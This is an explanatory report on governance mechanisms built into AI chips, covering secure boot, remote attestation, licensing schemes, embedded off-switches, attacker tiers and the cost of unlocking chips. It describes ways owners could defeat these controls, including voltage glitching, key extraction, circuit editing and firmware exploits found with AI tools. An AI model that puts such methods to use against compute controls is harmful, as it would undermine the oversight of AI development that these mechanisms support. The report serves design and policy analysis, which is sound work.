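# Tamper Resistance and Adversary Models for Governance Mechanisms Built into AI Chips

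## What on-chip governance mechanisms do and what tampering with them means

On-chip governance mechanisms are functions in the hardware or firmware of an AI chip that report on or limit how the owner uses the chip. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a device's own controllers, beneath the operating system. Other products already contain similar functions. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives three examples: the iPhone blocks unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use the Trusted Platform Module, a small security device, to combat cheating. Proposals for on-chip governance would apply these techniques to AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of these chips.

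One motive for building governance mechanisms into chips is export control. The United States restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China in October 2022, but according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), neither the exporters nor the Department of Commerce had a reliable way to find out who held a chip after it left the country. One smuggler reportedly bought 2,400 of these chips through a Malaysian front company, ran them in a data centre there long enough to satisfy inspectors, and then sent them to China. The other motive is that states may make agreements on how they develop AI. Each side would want proof that the other was keeping to the terms, but neither would want to show its code.

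Much of the earlier work on chip security aimed to protect a device's user from outsiders. With governance mechanisms, the user may be the attacker, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A company or state that wants to defeat the mechanism has the chip in its own building and can work on it with its own tools for as long as it likes.

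### The parts of an AI server

Nvidia's NVL72 is a Blackwell-generation rack system with 72 accelerators. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), each tray carries four accelerators, two general-purpose processors (CPUs) that manage them, and four network cards.

The accelerator die, a piece of silicon, does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory close beside it holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the intermediate results. On Nvidia's older H100, about 3 terabytes a second pass between the die and this memory. Direct links to neighbouring accelerators carry 0.9 terabytes a second, and the route through the network card to the wider network carries 0.13. A management controller, a small separate computer on its own network, lets the data centre's staff monitor the machine.

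Several of these parts have their own processors and firmware, though high-bandwidth memory so far has little or no programmable logic. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small control processors on each accelerator, and one group of them has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. A governance function could therefore sit in several places, and its location affects how easily an owner can interfere with it. Signals that stay inside the accelerator die are hard to reach. A separate card in a spare slot is quicker to add to existing machines, but an owner can more easily detach it or feed it false readings.

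### One firmware image from the factory to start-up

All of these functions depend on the chip running the right firmware. To ensure this, the chipmaker usually starts by creating a pair of cryptographic keys before the chip leaves the factory: a private key, which it keeps and uses to make signatures, and a public key, which can only check them. It then stores the public key, or a short fingerprint of it, in the chip's one-time fuses, tiny elements that an electrical pulse permanently changes. These fuses and a small piece of unchangeable start-up code form the root of trust. Every later check on the device assumes that these two parts are sound, because nothing on the device verifies them.

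Suppose the company's engineers finish version 8 of the firmware. They compute a hash of the image, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the file, and sign the hash with the private key. The signed image goes into ordinary flash memory on the circuit board. The owner may be able to overwrite that memory, but this does no harm as long as the next step works.

When the machine starts, the start-up code reads the image, recomputes its hash and checks the signature against the key in the fuses. If the check fails, the chip does not start. This process, called secure boot, would still accept an older version, such as version 5, that has a genuine signature but may have a known flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by comparing the version number with a minimum kept in secure non-volatile memory, which holds its contents without power and which the owner cannot write to.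 Once version 8 is running, the device raises the minimum to 8, and older versions no longer load. A chip can also keep such a count by burning one more fuse for each increase, so that the count can only rise, though O'Gara and colleagues think this is practical only for counts that rise rarely and stay low.

The checks described so far all happen on the chip itself. Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check which firmware a chip has loaded. The chip signs a statement identifying the firmware, using a private key that never leaves the device, and the distant party checks the signature against a register of known chips. Remote attestation is often used with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. A TEE can produce a signed record of the software that trained a model, but it cannot stop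 the owner from running other software outside it. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its TEE was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

An attack can succeed without breaking any of the cryptography in this chain. In the most common physical attack on secure boot that Petrie and Aarne describe, the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment the start-up code checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the check can wrongly pass. Designers can counter this by repeating the check several times and comparing the results. Other attackers read the chip's private key, which lets them make another machine pose as that chip, so its attestations can no longer be trusted.

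### Four functions, and two kinds of promise

O'Gara and colleagues sort the proposals into four groups by function. Their report grew out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers.

| Function | What the chip would do | What the other party gets | How an owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting workloads | Measure the computation and sign the result | Evidence of past use | Falsify the meter, or split the work among several providers |
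| Reporting location | Answer timed messages from servers at known places | Evidence of where the chip is | Copy the key to another chip, which answers from a permitted place |
| Limiting cluster size | Exchange data at high speed only with a set number of other chips | A limit on future use | Alter a few chips so that they pass data between clusters |
| Licensing | Run at full capacity only under a valid licence | A limit on future use | Tamper with the usage meter or the part that slows the chip |

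Licensing has the most detailed early design, set out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), which would add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update. The functions also differ in how much tampering an owner needs to do to defeat them. An owner who attacks licences chip by chip must repeat the work on every chip, but could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate by altering only a few devices.

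The third column matters most for hardware security. A successful attack on a mechanism that only reports is tolerable as long as someone discovers it. Discovery comes too late for a mechanism that limits future use, because the owner already has an unrestricted chip.

Engineers use separate terms for different kinds of protection. A tamper-evident device shows traces of interference that an inspector can find, like the foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle. A tamper-resistant device is difficult and expensive to interfere with, like a steel safe, which a burglar with the right drill and enough time can still open. A tamper-responsive device detects interference as it happens and acts on it, as some cash-transport cases do by spraying the banknotes with dye when forced open. A chip might respond by erasing the keys or destroying the circuit. The literature also uses "tamper-proof",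 which O'Gara and colleagues define as protection that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat.

### Verifying past use

The first detailed proposal was purely a reporting mechanism. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system that would let governments check that nobody had trained a large model in breach of agreed rules. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage, and keep a hash of the copy where the owner could not change it. The owner would also have to keep a transcript of every training run, including its data and settings, so that an inspector could confirm that the run produces the hashed weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Rollback protection would stop an owner from loading any firmware that the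 chipmaker had already signed without the logging function.

Shavit wrote that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine both attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware. He therefore proposed inspecting a random sample of chips afterwards. He argued that most hardware attacks do physical damage that is nearly impossible to hide, especially if the packaging is tamper-evident. The inspector needs to find only one chip from the forbidden run that has either an incriminating hash in its log or signs of tampering.

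The number of inspections follows from simple probability. Let *C* be the number of chips the owner has, *a* the operations one chip performs in a day, *H* the computation done after the run has passed the permitted threshold, *T* the length of that stage in days, and *f* the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day. The run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. If inspectors come round once in every *T* days, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part and holds a telling snapshot is

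$$q = \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1 - e^{-fT}\right)$$

After *s* inspections the chance of having missed the run altogether is about (1 − *q*)<sup>*s*</sup>. To catch it with probability *p*, the inspectors therefore need

$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

Shavit reduces the number of inspections for runs that outlast one round, since the same chips can be inspected in several rounds. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, monthly rounds and one snapshot every ten days, an owner of 100,000 H100s would face about 770 inspections a year to catch runs of roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations. For runs the size of GPT-3, about thirty times smaller, the figure is 24,300, equal to almost a quarter of the owner's chips. For a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculated that catching runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 232,000 inspections a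 year, or 232 inspectors at a thousand chips each. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

These figures assume that inspectors detect tampering on every altered chip they examine. If they missed it half the time, they would need about twice as many visits to catch an owner who had altered every chip in the run. Even a mediocre seal could therefore be useful, because the owner would have to avoid detection on every chip inspected. An attack that left no trace would defeat the scheme no matter how many chips inspectors examined.

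### Binding future use

Inspection deters owners who fear being caught, but it does little against those who don't, such as a state that openly leaves an agreement and keeps its data centres. Inspectors might find broken seals, but the breach would already be known and the accelerators would still work. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore require an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rules or extract the secret keys. Their proposal, flexHEG, combines such an enclosure with a separate processor that checks that the rules are followed.

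Destroying a chip's ability to compute is harder than deleting a secret to protect it, as O'Gara and colleagues note. The protection must also keep working while the chip is switched off or in transit, which probably requires a battery inside the enclosure.

Licences can narrow the gap between the two kinds of promise. A regulator could make each renewal depend on evidence that the owner has kept the rules so far, so an owner caught cheating would lose the next licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that firmware and software alone might be enough to set this up. But the threat works only while the owner cannot disable the licence check, so the arrangement still depends on the chip's physical resistance to tampering.

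Two reports published in January 2024 brought these limits on use into the American policy debate. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors, looked for technical features that might justify exempting some chips from export controls. According to O'Gara and colleagues, it proposed licensing and a "fixed set", a group of chips that communicate at high speed only with each other. The CNAS report proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and any applicable licence were up to date.

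CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had much of the required functionality but lacked hardening, because commercial versions are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It proposed a staged approach. First, firmware updates would add an early form of operating licence to exported chips, as an extra precaution in places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper evidence would come next, and could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would work towards full tamper-proofing, reducing the need for inspections. Chips would therefore carry the licence before they were protected against a determined owner, which is presumably why the report describes the first stage as an additional measure.

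The report estimated, without a trial to support the figure, that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with between 18 months and 4 years of involved technical effort. CNAS repeated in December 2024 that existing mechanisms "must be significantly hardened". O'Gara and colleagues give one reason why earlier methods of protecting chips can't simply be applied to AI accelerators. Much of the research concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power, whereas an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, and its enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in.

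## Who the attackers are and what they can do

Whether a chip is hard enough to tamper with depends on who the attacker is. Designers therefore work from an adversary model, which describes the money and skill of the attacker they want to withstand, how that attacker reaches the chip, whether it minds getting caught, and how many working chips it needs.

### Money, people and skill

The most detailed scale of attackers' resources comes from work on a related problem, the theft of AI models. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and sorted hostile operations into five levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reprints the definitions.

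| Level | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
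| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public research, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The leading states can each run more than a hundred operations a year at level 4, but only a handful at level 5. RAND points out that a state with laboratories and trained staff already in place pays only the extra cost of the next operation, which is much lower than the cost of starting from nothing, so these budgets can overstate the price of an attack. The experts agreed less about levels 4 and 5 than about levels 1 to 3, and their views varied widely on physical access and supply-chain attacks, which matter most for a mechanism inside a chip.

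*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) applies the same idea to governance mechanisms, with three tiers of attacker. Commercial firms that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties would mostly attack the logic, by looking for weak secure boot, disguising their workloads, or exploiting errors in the code that checks licences. Well-resourced non-state groups could add some physical attacks using equipment already on sale. They could disturb the chip's voltage during a check, or work out a key from tiny changes in power use or electromagnetic emissions (a side-channel attack). States have semiconductor laboratories, where they can strip off the packaging, probe the wires and edit the circuit with a focused ion beam, a machine that removes or deposits material at microscopic scale.

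However, the labels "state" and "non-state" do not reliably indicate an attacker's budget. The main threat considered in Petrie (2025), *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, is a non-state group with hardware expertise, such as a clandestine $1 billion project, that wants to secretly unlock 10,000 chips or more. On RAND's scale, only the top priorities of the most capable states get that much money. Petrie treats a state that attacks openly as a separate, more ambitious case.

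Smugglers are among the less skilled attackers, but they may handle many chips. According to TRT World, US prosecutors have accused China-linked rings of trying to smuggle more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors into China. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. Smugglers would not need a laboratory if someone else sold a ready-made way to unlock the chips.

### What changes when the owner is the attacker

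The operator of an ordinary data centre helps defend the machines. Its guards and locked cages keep strangers away from them, and its staff can disconnect a server that behaves oddly. Current security products depend heavily on this protection. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), current trusted execution environments (TEEs) are not secure against physical attack, so blockchain applications that use them must trust cloud companies to guard the hardware. When the owner wants to defeat a governance mechanism, the party guarding the hardware is also the attacker.

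Except for insiders, the attackers RAND describes start outside the organisation and have to gain access, whereas a chip's owner already has it. The owner can also buy spare chips and destroy them in practice attacks until the method works, without alerting the defender. If it finds a flaw in the circuits themselves, that flaw cannot be fixed in chips already sold.

O'Gara and colleagues report that some of the necessary tools are getting cheaper, including focused ion beams and the scanning electron microscopes that attackers use to map a chip. Semiconductor manufacturers need similar equipment to find faults in their own products, so its sale is hard to restrict. Newer side-channel methods use machine learning to get past established defences. But chips are also being designed with smaller features and more layers of wiring, which make a particular security circuit harder to find and alter.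 Petrie adds that the manufacturing processes used for AI accelerators produce features finer than most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve. Neither paper measures whether attacks are becoming easier or harder overall.

Existing security parts may also be weaker when used for governance than their record suggests. O'Gara and colleagues warn that engineers designed TEEs, counters and secure memory against other threats, and that attackers will have more reason to attack these parts once governance depends on them.

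Physical possession is only one kind of access. A customer who rents accelerators from a cloud company can attack them only through software. An insider at the chipmaker or the licensing authority might leak a signing key, which hardening the chip would not prevent. A supplier might plant a weakness during design, fabrication or packaging. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because one hidden change affects every chip in a production run.

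### Covert and overt attackers

Two attackers with the same budget will behave differently if only one fears discovery. O'Gara and colleagues follow CNAS in distinguishing three situations. In a minimally adversarial situation, attackers spend little and are very averse to getting caught. In a covertly adversarial situation, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial situation, they spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

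The flexHEG proposal describes a company under domestic regulation as a covert adversary. Every employee who knows about the cheating is a potential whistleblower, so the company would probably involve only a few trusted people. If inspectors come at random, it has to choose alterations that are hard to detect, or alter only a few chips and report them lost. Firmware flaws would suit it well because it could plausibly claim they were accidental. The number of people involved can still grow large, as it did at Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in cheating on emissions tests.

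A state that signs a treaty and breaks it in secret is also covert, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to the attack. It may also have helped design the hardware, since states are more likely to trust a device they helped build. It could then have left a deliberate weakness, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one particular kind of laser. Foreign intelligence services and random inspections would still limit what it could do. If the treaty requires only verification, the state gains nothing by attacking the chips openly, because the other parties would see that it was breaking the treaty.

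If the treaty also limits future use, a state that openly abandons it can put thousands of technical experts to work, choose the fastest method over the cleanest, and set up something like a production line. The remaining questions are how many accelerators it can get running, how soon, and at what price.

### The cost of an unlocked chip

A simple formula helps here. Suppose an attacker wants *N* usable chips. It first spends a fixed sum *F* on working out the attack. Each chip costs *P* to buy and *c* in labour and machine time to alter, and a share *p* of the chips do not survive. To end up with *N* working chips, the attacker has to start with *N*/(1 − *p*). Dividing the total bill by *N* gives

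$$\text{cost per usable chip} = \frac{F}{N} + \frac{P + c}{1 - p}$$

In an invented example, an attacker wants 10,000 working chips. Research costs $50 million, each chip costs $30,000 to buy and $5,000 in labour to alter, and 20 per cent of the chips are ruined. The attacker must buy 12,500 chips and pays $48,750 for each one that works. That is $18,750 more than the purchase price, made up of $5,000 for research, $6,250 for labour and $7,500 for ruined chips. At these prices, Petrie's $1 billion project could buy and alter the 12,500 chips for $437.5 million and have $562.5 million left for research.

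| What changes | Cost per usable chip |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the values above) | $48,750 |
| The attacker wants only 100 chips | $543,750 |
| The attacker wants 100,000 chips | $44,250 |
| Labour rises to $50,000 a chip | $105,000 |
| Nine chips in ten are ruined | $355,000 |
| One secret opens every chip, with no labour or losses per chip | $35,000 |

Making the attack hard to invent protects mainly against small attackers. The owner of a large fleet can spread the cost of the research over so many chips that it adds little to the cost of attacking each one. A budget of $1 billion, RAND's top level, comes to $100,000 a chip for 10,000 chips but $1,000 a chip for a million. To deter a large owner, designers have to raise the labour or the losses on each chip.

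The comparison also depends on what else the attacker could do. A smuggler's customer would weigh $48,750 against the black-market price of an unrestricted accelerator. A state whose licences have just ended has already paid for its chips and can't use them while they are locked, so it can count only research and labour, which come to $11,250 per usable chip. A covert attacker has to add the expected cost of getting caught, which the formula leaves out.

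Sources disagree on whether physical attacks can reach this scale. Ansari thinks that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable states. The flexHEG proposal says a state might set up a systematic process for attacking many accelerators, depending on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost per chip. Neither source gives figures for the work involved.

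The number of machines an attacker needs depends on how many edits each chip requires. If one hour on an ion-beam machine is enough, two machines could edit 12,500 chips within a year. If each chip needs 1,000 one-hour edits, the same job would take about 1,400 machines running day and night. Ansari's judgement looks doubtful in the first case but safe in the second.

Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks for a valid licence and stops a piece of essential logic if there is none. An attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If each edit succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the chip, then 37 per cent of chips would survive 1,000 edits and about one in 22,000 would survive 10,000. Real failures may well be less damaging or less independent, and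 an attacker would look for a shortcut that disables many blocks together.

### When one secret opens every chip

The last row of the table describes a worse failure, in which the designer has stored the same secret key in every chip and the chips use it to recognise valid licences. The attacker can open a few chips, read the key and write its own licences for all the others. This avoids the labour and losses of altering each chip, so the attacker pays only for the research and the chips themselves. Even if reading the key destroys 100 chips, that adds $300 to the cost of each of 10,000 usable ones. The attacker can then give or sell the key to others, who have no research to pay for.

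Designers can limit the damage by having fewer chips share each secret. If extracting one more secret costs *S* once the method exists, and *m* chips share that secret, extraction adds *S*/*m* to the cost of each chip. With *S* at $500,000, again an invented figure, extraction adds $50 per chip if 10,000 chips share a key, $500 if 1,000 share it, and $500,000 if every chip has its own. In the last case, the attacker would do better to buy chips elsewhere.

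Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip. Each block holds only the licensing authority's public key, which the designer fixes in the circuit so that an owner cannot replace it. The secret that needs protecting is the private key the authority uses to sign licences. A thief who obtained this key could issue unlimited licences to every chip that accepts it, so Petrie proposes using different signing keys for different batches and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence.

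Remote attestation needs a private key on each device. If every key is unique, stealing one compromises only that chip, and a verifier that sees the same identity in two places has reason to suspect that the key was copied.

### AI systems that look for flaws in firmware

A firmware flaw is much like a shared key, in that an attacker can do the hard work once and reuse the result on many chips. One common kind is the buffer overflow, where a program writes more data than it has reserved room for, letting an attacker overwrite adjacent memory. To exploit such a flaw, the attacker obtains the firmware image, reverse-engineers it, finds the error, writes code to exploit it and tests that code on a real chip. The finished program may then run on every chip with the same firmware, without drilling into or ruining the hardware.

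Most of the cost of an attack is skilled labor, and AI systems that search code for flaws can reduce that cost. Newer language models have gone beyond the offensive cyber abilities that O'Gara and colleagues still described as nascent in 2025.

Cheaper vulnerability research helps small attackers most. Suppose a software attack on 100 chips needs $50 million of research. At $30,000 per chip, each usable chip costs $530,000 in total. If AI tools cut the research cost to $500,000, that total falls to $35,000. For an attacker with 10,000 chips, the same saving lowers the total per chip only from $35,000 to $30,050. The $500,000 of research would fit within the $1 million budget of RAND's third level, which includes criminal groups, but an attacker without chips would need another $3 million to buy 100 of them. Cheaper research also helps the firms in Ansari's commercial tier, which would attack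 logic and firmware anyway.

The chipmaker can use the same tools, and it has the source code, so it can look for flaws before the chips ship. After that, it has to get repairs installed, but an owner who has found a useful flaw will not want the update, and nobody can repair start-up code permanently built into the chip. A check built into fixed circuits leaves less code to search with these tools, though errors in its logic could still be exploitable.

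An AI system's high score on hacking ordinary software and networks is only indirect evidence that it could hack AI accelerators. Accelerator firmware is mostly closed and runs on specialised control processors, and an attacker needs the hardware or a faithful simulation of it to test an exploit. A more direct evaluation would give an AI system a signed firmware image and a locked accelerator, and record whether it could make the chip run without a valid licence. It would also need to report whether the same method worked on a second chip, to help show whether the attack scales.

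### The designer as the buyer's adversary

Buyers have their own adversary model, in which the attacker is the chip's designer or the government with power over that company. In 2025, China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether features that check a chip's location could serve as backdoors (hidden ways past a device's normal protections) giving the United States access to secure systems. TRT World reports that Nvidia firmly denies the accusation. The exchange is good evidence that the buyer's government distrusts the supplier, but it does not establish what the hardware contains.

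Nvidia would find it difficult to prove its case. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and O'Gara and colleagues note that complexity hinders attackers but also makes malicious circuits hidden in the design harder to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for verification that relies on features built into the chip.

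Licensing is openly designed to let an outside party stop the chip by declining to renew its licence. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist giving a few chip-producing countries this leverage. Comparisons with nuclear inspection do not remove the objection, because the International Atomic Energy Agency works with its member states' consent and cannot switch off their facilities remotely.

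Accidents and third parties can also harm the buyer. Petrie notes that if somebody destroyed every copy of the authority's signing keys, all the chips that depend on them would stop working permanently. Petrie therefore sets a security goal that nobody can use the blocks to shut out legitimate users, leak their data or corrupt their calculations.

Corrupted calculations may be the hardest of these for an owner to notice. The flexHEG proposal considers sabotage triggered by a signal or a timer, as well as small, unpredictable errors that slow a rival's AI work without causing an obvious breakdown. It cites as a precedent Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

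The buyer's and supplier's fears are hard to address together. A cautious buyer would ask for the design files, sample chips to cut open and perhaps a place on the design team. All of these would also help a buyer who planned to unlock the chips later.

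## Licences that switch chips on and off

An operating licence for a chip works much like a top-up code for a prepayment electricity meter. The chip runs until it has used up its allowance, then stops until the owner enters a new code. The regulator can switch the chip off by no longer issuing codes, which works even if the owner disconnects the machine from the network to block an "off" signal.

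James Petrie has published two designs of this kind. One would be added to existing chips through a firmware update, and the other would build thousands of small licence checks into the circuits of future chips.

### A licence delivered by firmware

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) looked for the simplest scheme that could support American export controls within a year. The scheme had to cause approved owners little trouble, and the same licences had to work on future chips with better physical protection.

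The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number, and an allowance in clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor's work). Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under eight days.

To get a licence, the owner reads the identity numbers of its chips and sends them to the regulator in a file, by email if necessary. The regulator may also ask who will use the chips, where, and for what. If it approves, it signs the file with its private key and returns it, perhaps through the chipmaker's existing servers. The chips don't need a network connection for any of this. Petrie would not let chipmakers decide whether to grant licences, because they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. Several regulators could share the decision, with two-thirds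 of them needing to sign, for example. Baker and colleagues mention a milder arrangement in which the verifying party can observe but cannot veto.

When the machine starts, it first completes secure boot. The firmware then looks for a stored licence and makes four checks:

1. The identity number in the file must match the chip's own.
2. The licence number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
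3. The allowance must be reasonable (a negative number fails, for instance).
4. The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

If the file passes, the firmware records the licence number as used and only then adds the allowance to a meter. If it added the allowance first, an owner might be able to cut the power before the firmware recorded the number, and then use the licence again. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence, so an owner can avoid interruptions by storing several. A chip without a valid licence reports an error and computes nothing.

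The scheme needs firmware verification because the licence check is only code, and without verification an owner could load firmware that omits it. It also needs rollback protection because the chipmaker has already signed firmware versions without the check, and the chip would otherwise still load them.

The chip must also keep a record of which licences it has used, even when the power is off, so it needs secure non-volatile memory. Signing the record would not be enough, since an owner who could write to the memory could restore an earlier record and its valid signature. The chip's identity number needs the same protection, because owners who could change it could run thousands of chips on one licence.

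Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare one-time fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, a chip could accept one licence every 18 days. It also loses any remaining allowance when it powers down, so each restart needs a new licence, and the chip could start at most 100 times. Larger licences would save fuses, but each power cut would waste more of the allowance, and a chip would run for longer after the regulator stopped issuing licences.

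For chips with no suitable memory, Petrie instead proposes that the chip generate a random number each time it starts and that the regulator sign a permission valid only for that number. Old permissions become useless, but the owner has to contact the regulator at every start.

### Whether existing chips could do this within a year

Petrie bases the argument that Nvidia's H100 could support licensing on the company's product brief, which lists secure boot with code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. Rollback protection depends on secure non-volatile memory, so Petrie reasonably infers that the H100 has some. But Petrie could not tell how much of that memory was free, and a product brief is weak evidence of how well the protection would withstand an owner with laboratory equipment.

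The "within a year" estimate applies only to chips that have these features. Petrie roughly guessed three months for a proof of concept and six months for a more robust version, but cautioned that the details of chip architecture are not public. Licensing firmware would probably be simpler to develop than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it does not need to distinguish one kind of work from another.

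New chips could leave the factory with the firmware installed and the minimum version already raised, but owners of older chips would have to install it themselves. Petrie suggests requiring this by law, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. These measures would have little effect on someone who had already bought smuggled chips, so the chips that most concern export officials could keep running without licences.

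In an April 2026 review of the field, two years after Petrie's paper, Ansari still rated licensing based on existing commercial security features as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari put licensing that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips in a lower category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

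### The attacks Petrie concedes

Petrie acknowledges that, without changes to the hardware, the firmware scheme is open to physical attack. An owner might interfere with the signals that feed the meter, which Petrie calls difficult to prevent in general. An owner might also disable the part that halts the chip, and Petrie says only that the defence against this will depend on the implementation. Several meters that check one another would make tampering harder, but the owner must lose something when the meters disagree, such as the rest of the current licence.

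Other attacks don't require a laboratory. Owners could look for a way to run their work without triggering the firmware's check of the meter against the allowance. They could steal the regulator's signing key, or bribe one of the chipmaker's employees to create compromised firmware. They could also stockpile licences.

Petrie argues for going ahead despite these weaknesses because physical attacks are hard to scale. They may need expensive equipment and delicate work, and the attacker would have to repeat them reliably on thousands of chips. That is plausible for attacks on the wiring, although Petrie gives no costs or success rates. The argument doesn't apply to mistakes in the licensing code, because every chip with the same firmware would share them. Petrie therefore wants outside experts to attack the system before its release and a bounty programme to pay people who report flaws privately.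 Regulators could also refuse licences to chips that still run flawed firmware.

### Thousands of small off-switches

The firmware design has one licence check and one halting mechanism, so an attacker needs to succeed in only one place. The embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in September 2025 instead uses thousands of security blocks, each with its own meter, signature checker and random number generator. Each block also does a small, essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or directing packets of data left or right. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing this work and the chip's calculations go wrong.

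A block's allowance is zero whenever the power comes on. The block generates a 128-bit nonce, a random number meant for a single use. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner passes them to the licensing authority, which signs a licence for each one. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises by a set amount, then falls by one with each operation.

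This develops the random-number alternative in the firmware paper and removes the need to remember old licences. Suppose the authority licenses a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, twice a day for five years. It would sign about 3.65 × 10<sup>13</sup> licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one would be about 10<sup>-25</sup>. The controller that carries the nonces and licences needs little protection, because the blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted.

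The design creates a lot of traffic. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, enough for roughly 600 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, it would send 160 kilobytes. Either amount may worry the operator of an isolated data centre, because random-looking data could conceal a leak. In the example of a million chips, the authority would also have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second, unless blocks could share them.

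### How much of the chip the blocks would take up

The signature checker accounts for most of a block. Engineers have built circuits for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, and Petrie allows up to 40,000 for the whole block. One published random number generator needs only 70. For 10,000 blocks the total is

$$10{,}000 \times 40{,}000 = 400{,}000{,}000 \text{ transistors}$$

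The blocks would add 0.5 per cent to the transistor count of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, and 0.2 per cent to that of a chip with 200 billion. These figures exclude the wiring that carries nonces and licences around the chip. Petrie also expects that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the physical layout, and suggests putting them where there is slack in the signal timing.

A paper design is enough to show that the main components of an off-switch already exist and are small enough to fit on a chip. Only tests on silicon can show whether the finished chip would resist attack, because that depends on how the blocks share power and wiring and on how often an attempt to alter one block damages its neighbours. Ansari's 2026 review lists embedded off-switches, like on-chip metering in general, among the ideas that still lack working prototypes.

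### What many blocks protect against

An attacker who disables the halting mechanism in the firmware design gets an unrestricted chip, but if the attacker disables one of 10,000 embedded blocks, the other 9,999 still stop working when their allowance runs out. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. The designer can also place a block's security transistors right beside the ones that do its ordinary work, so a careless edit breaks the chip.

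The blocks have to cover every route through the chip, or an owner could adapt its programs to use only the parts that no block controls. Petrie would have auditors check that each path for data or calculation in the layout passes through several blocks.

The blocks must also fail independently, but they share a chip, so a disturbance in the power supply could affect many of them at once. Petrie proposes varying the timing of the checks from block to block and adding detectors that reset the allowance when they detect interference. If an attacker can retry without penalty, 10,000 blocks only make the attack 10,000 times longer. But if one failure also undoes every earlier success, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of beating each block would get through 1,000 of them only about once in 23,000 tries.

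So many blocks also create a risk for legitimate owners, who need all of them to work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one failure. Petrie thinks chipmakers can control this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits.

### Stolen keys and shared flaws

Extra blocks do not help if someone steals the authority's signing key or if the block's design contains a mistake. If the signature checker has a flaw that lets it accept a badly formed licence, all 10,000 copies will accept it. If the random number generators are predictable, nonces could repeat and old licences would work again.

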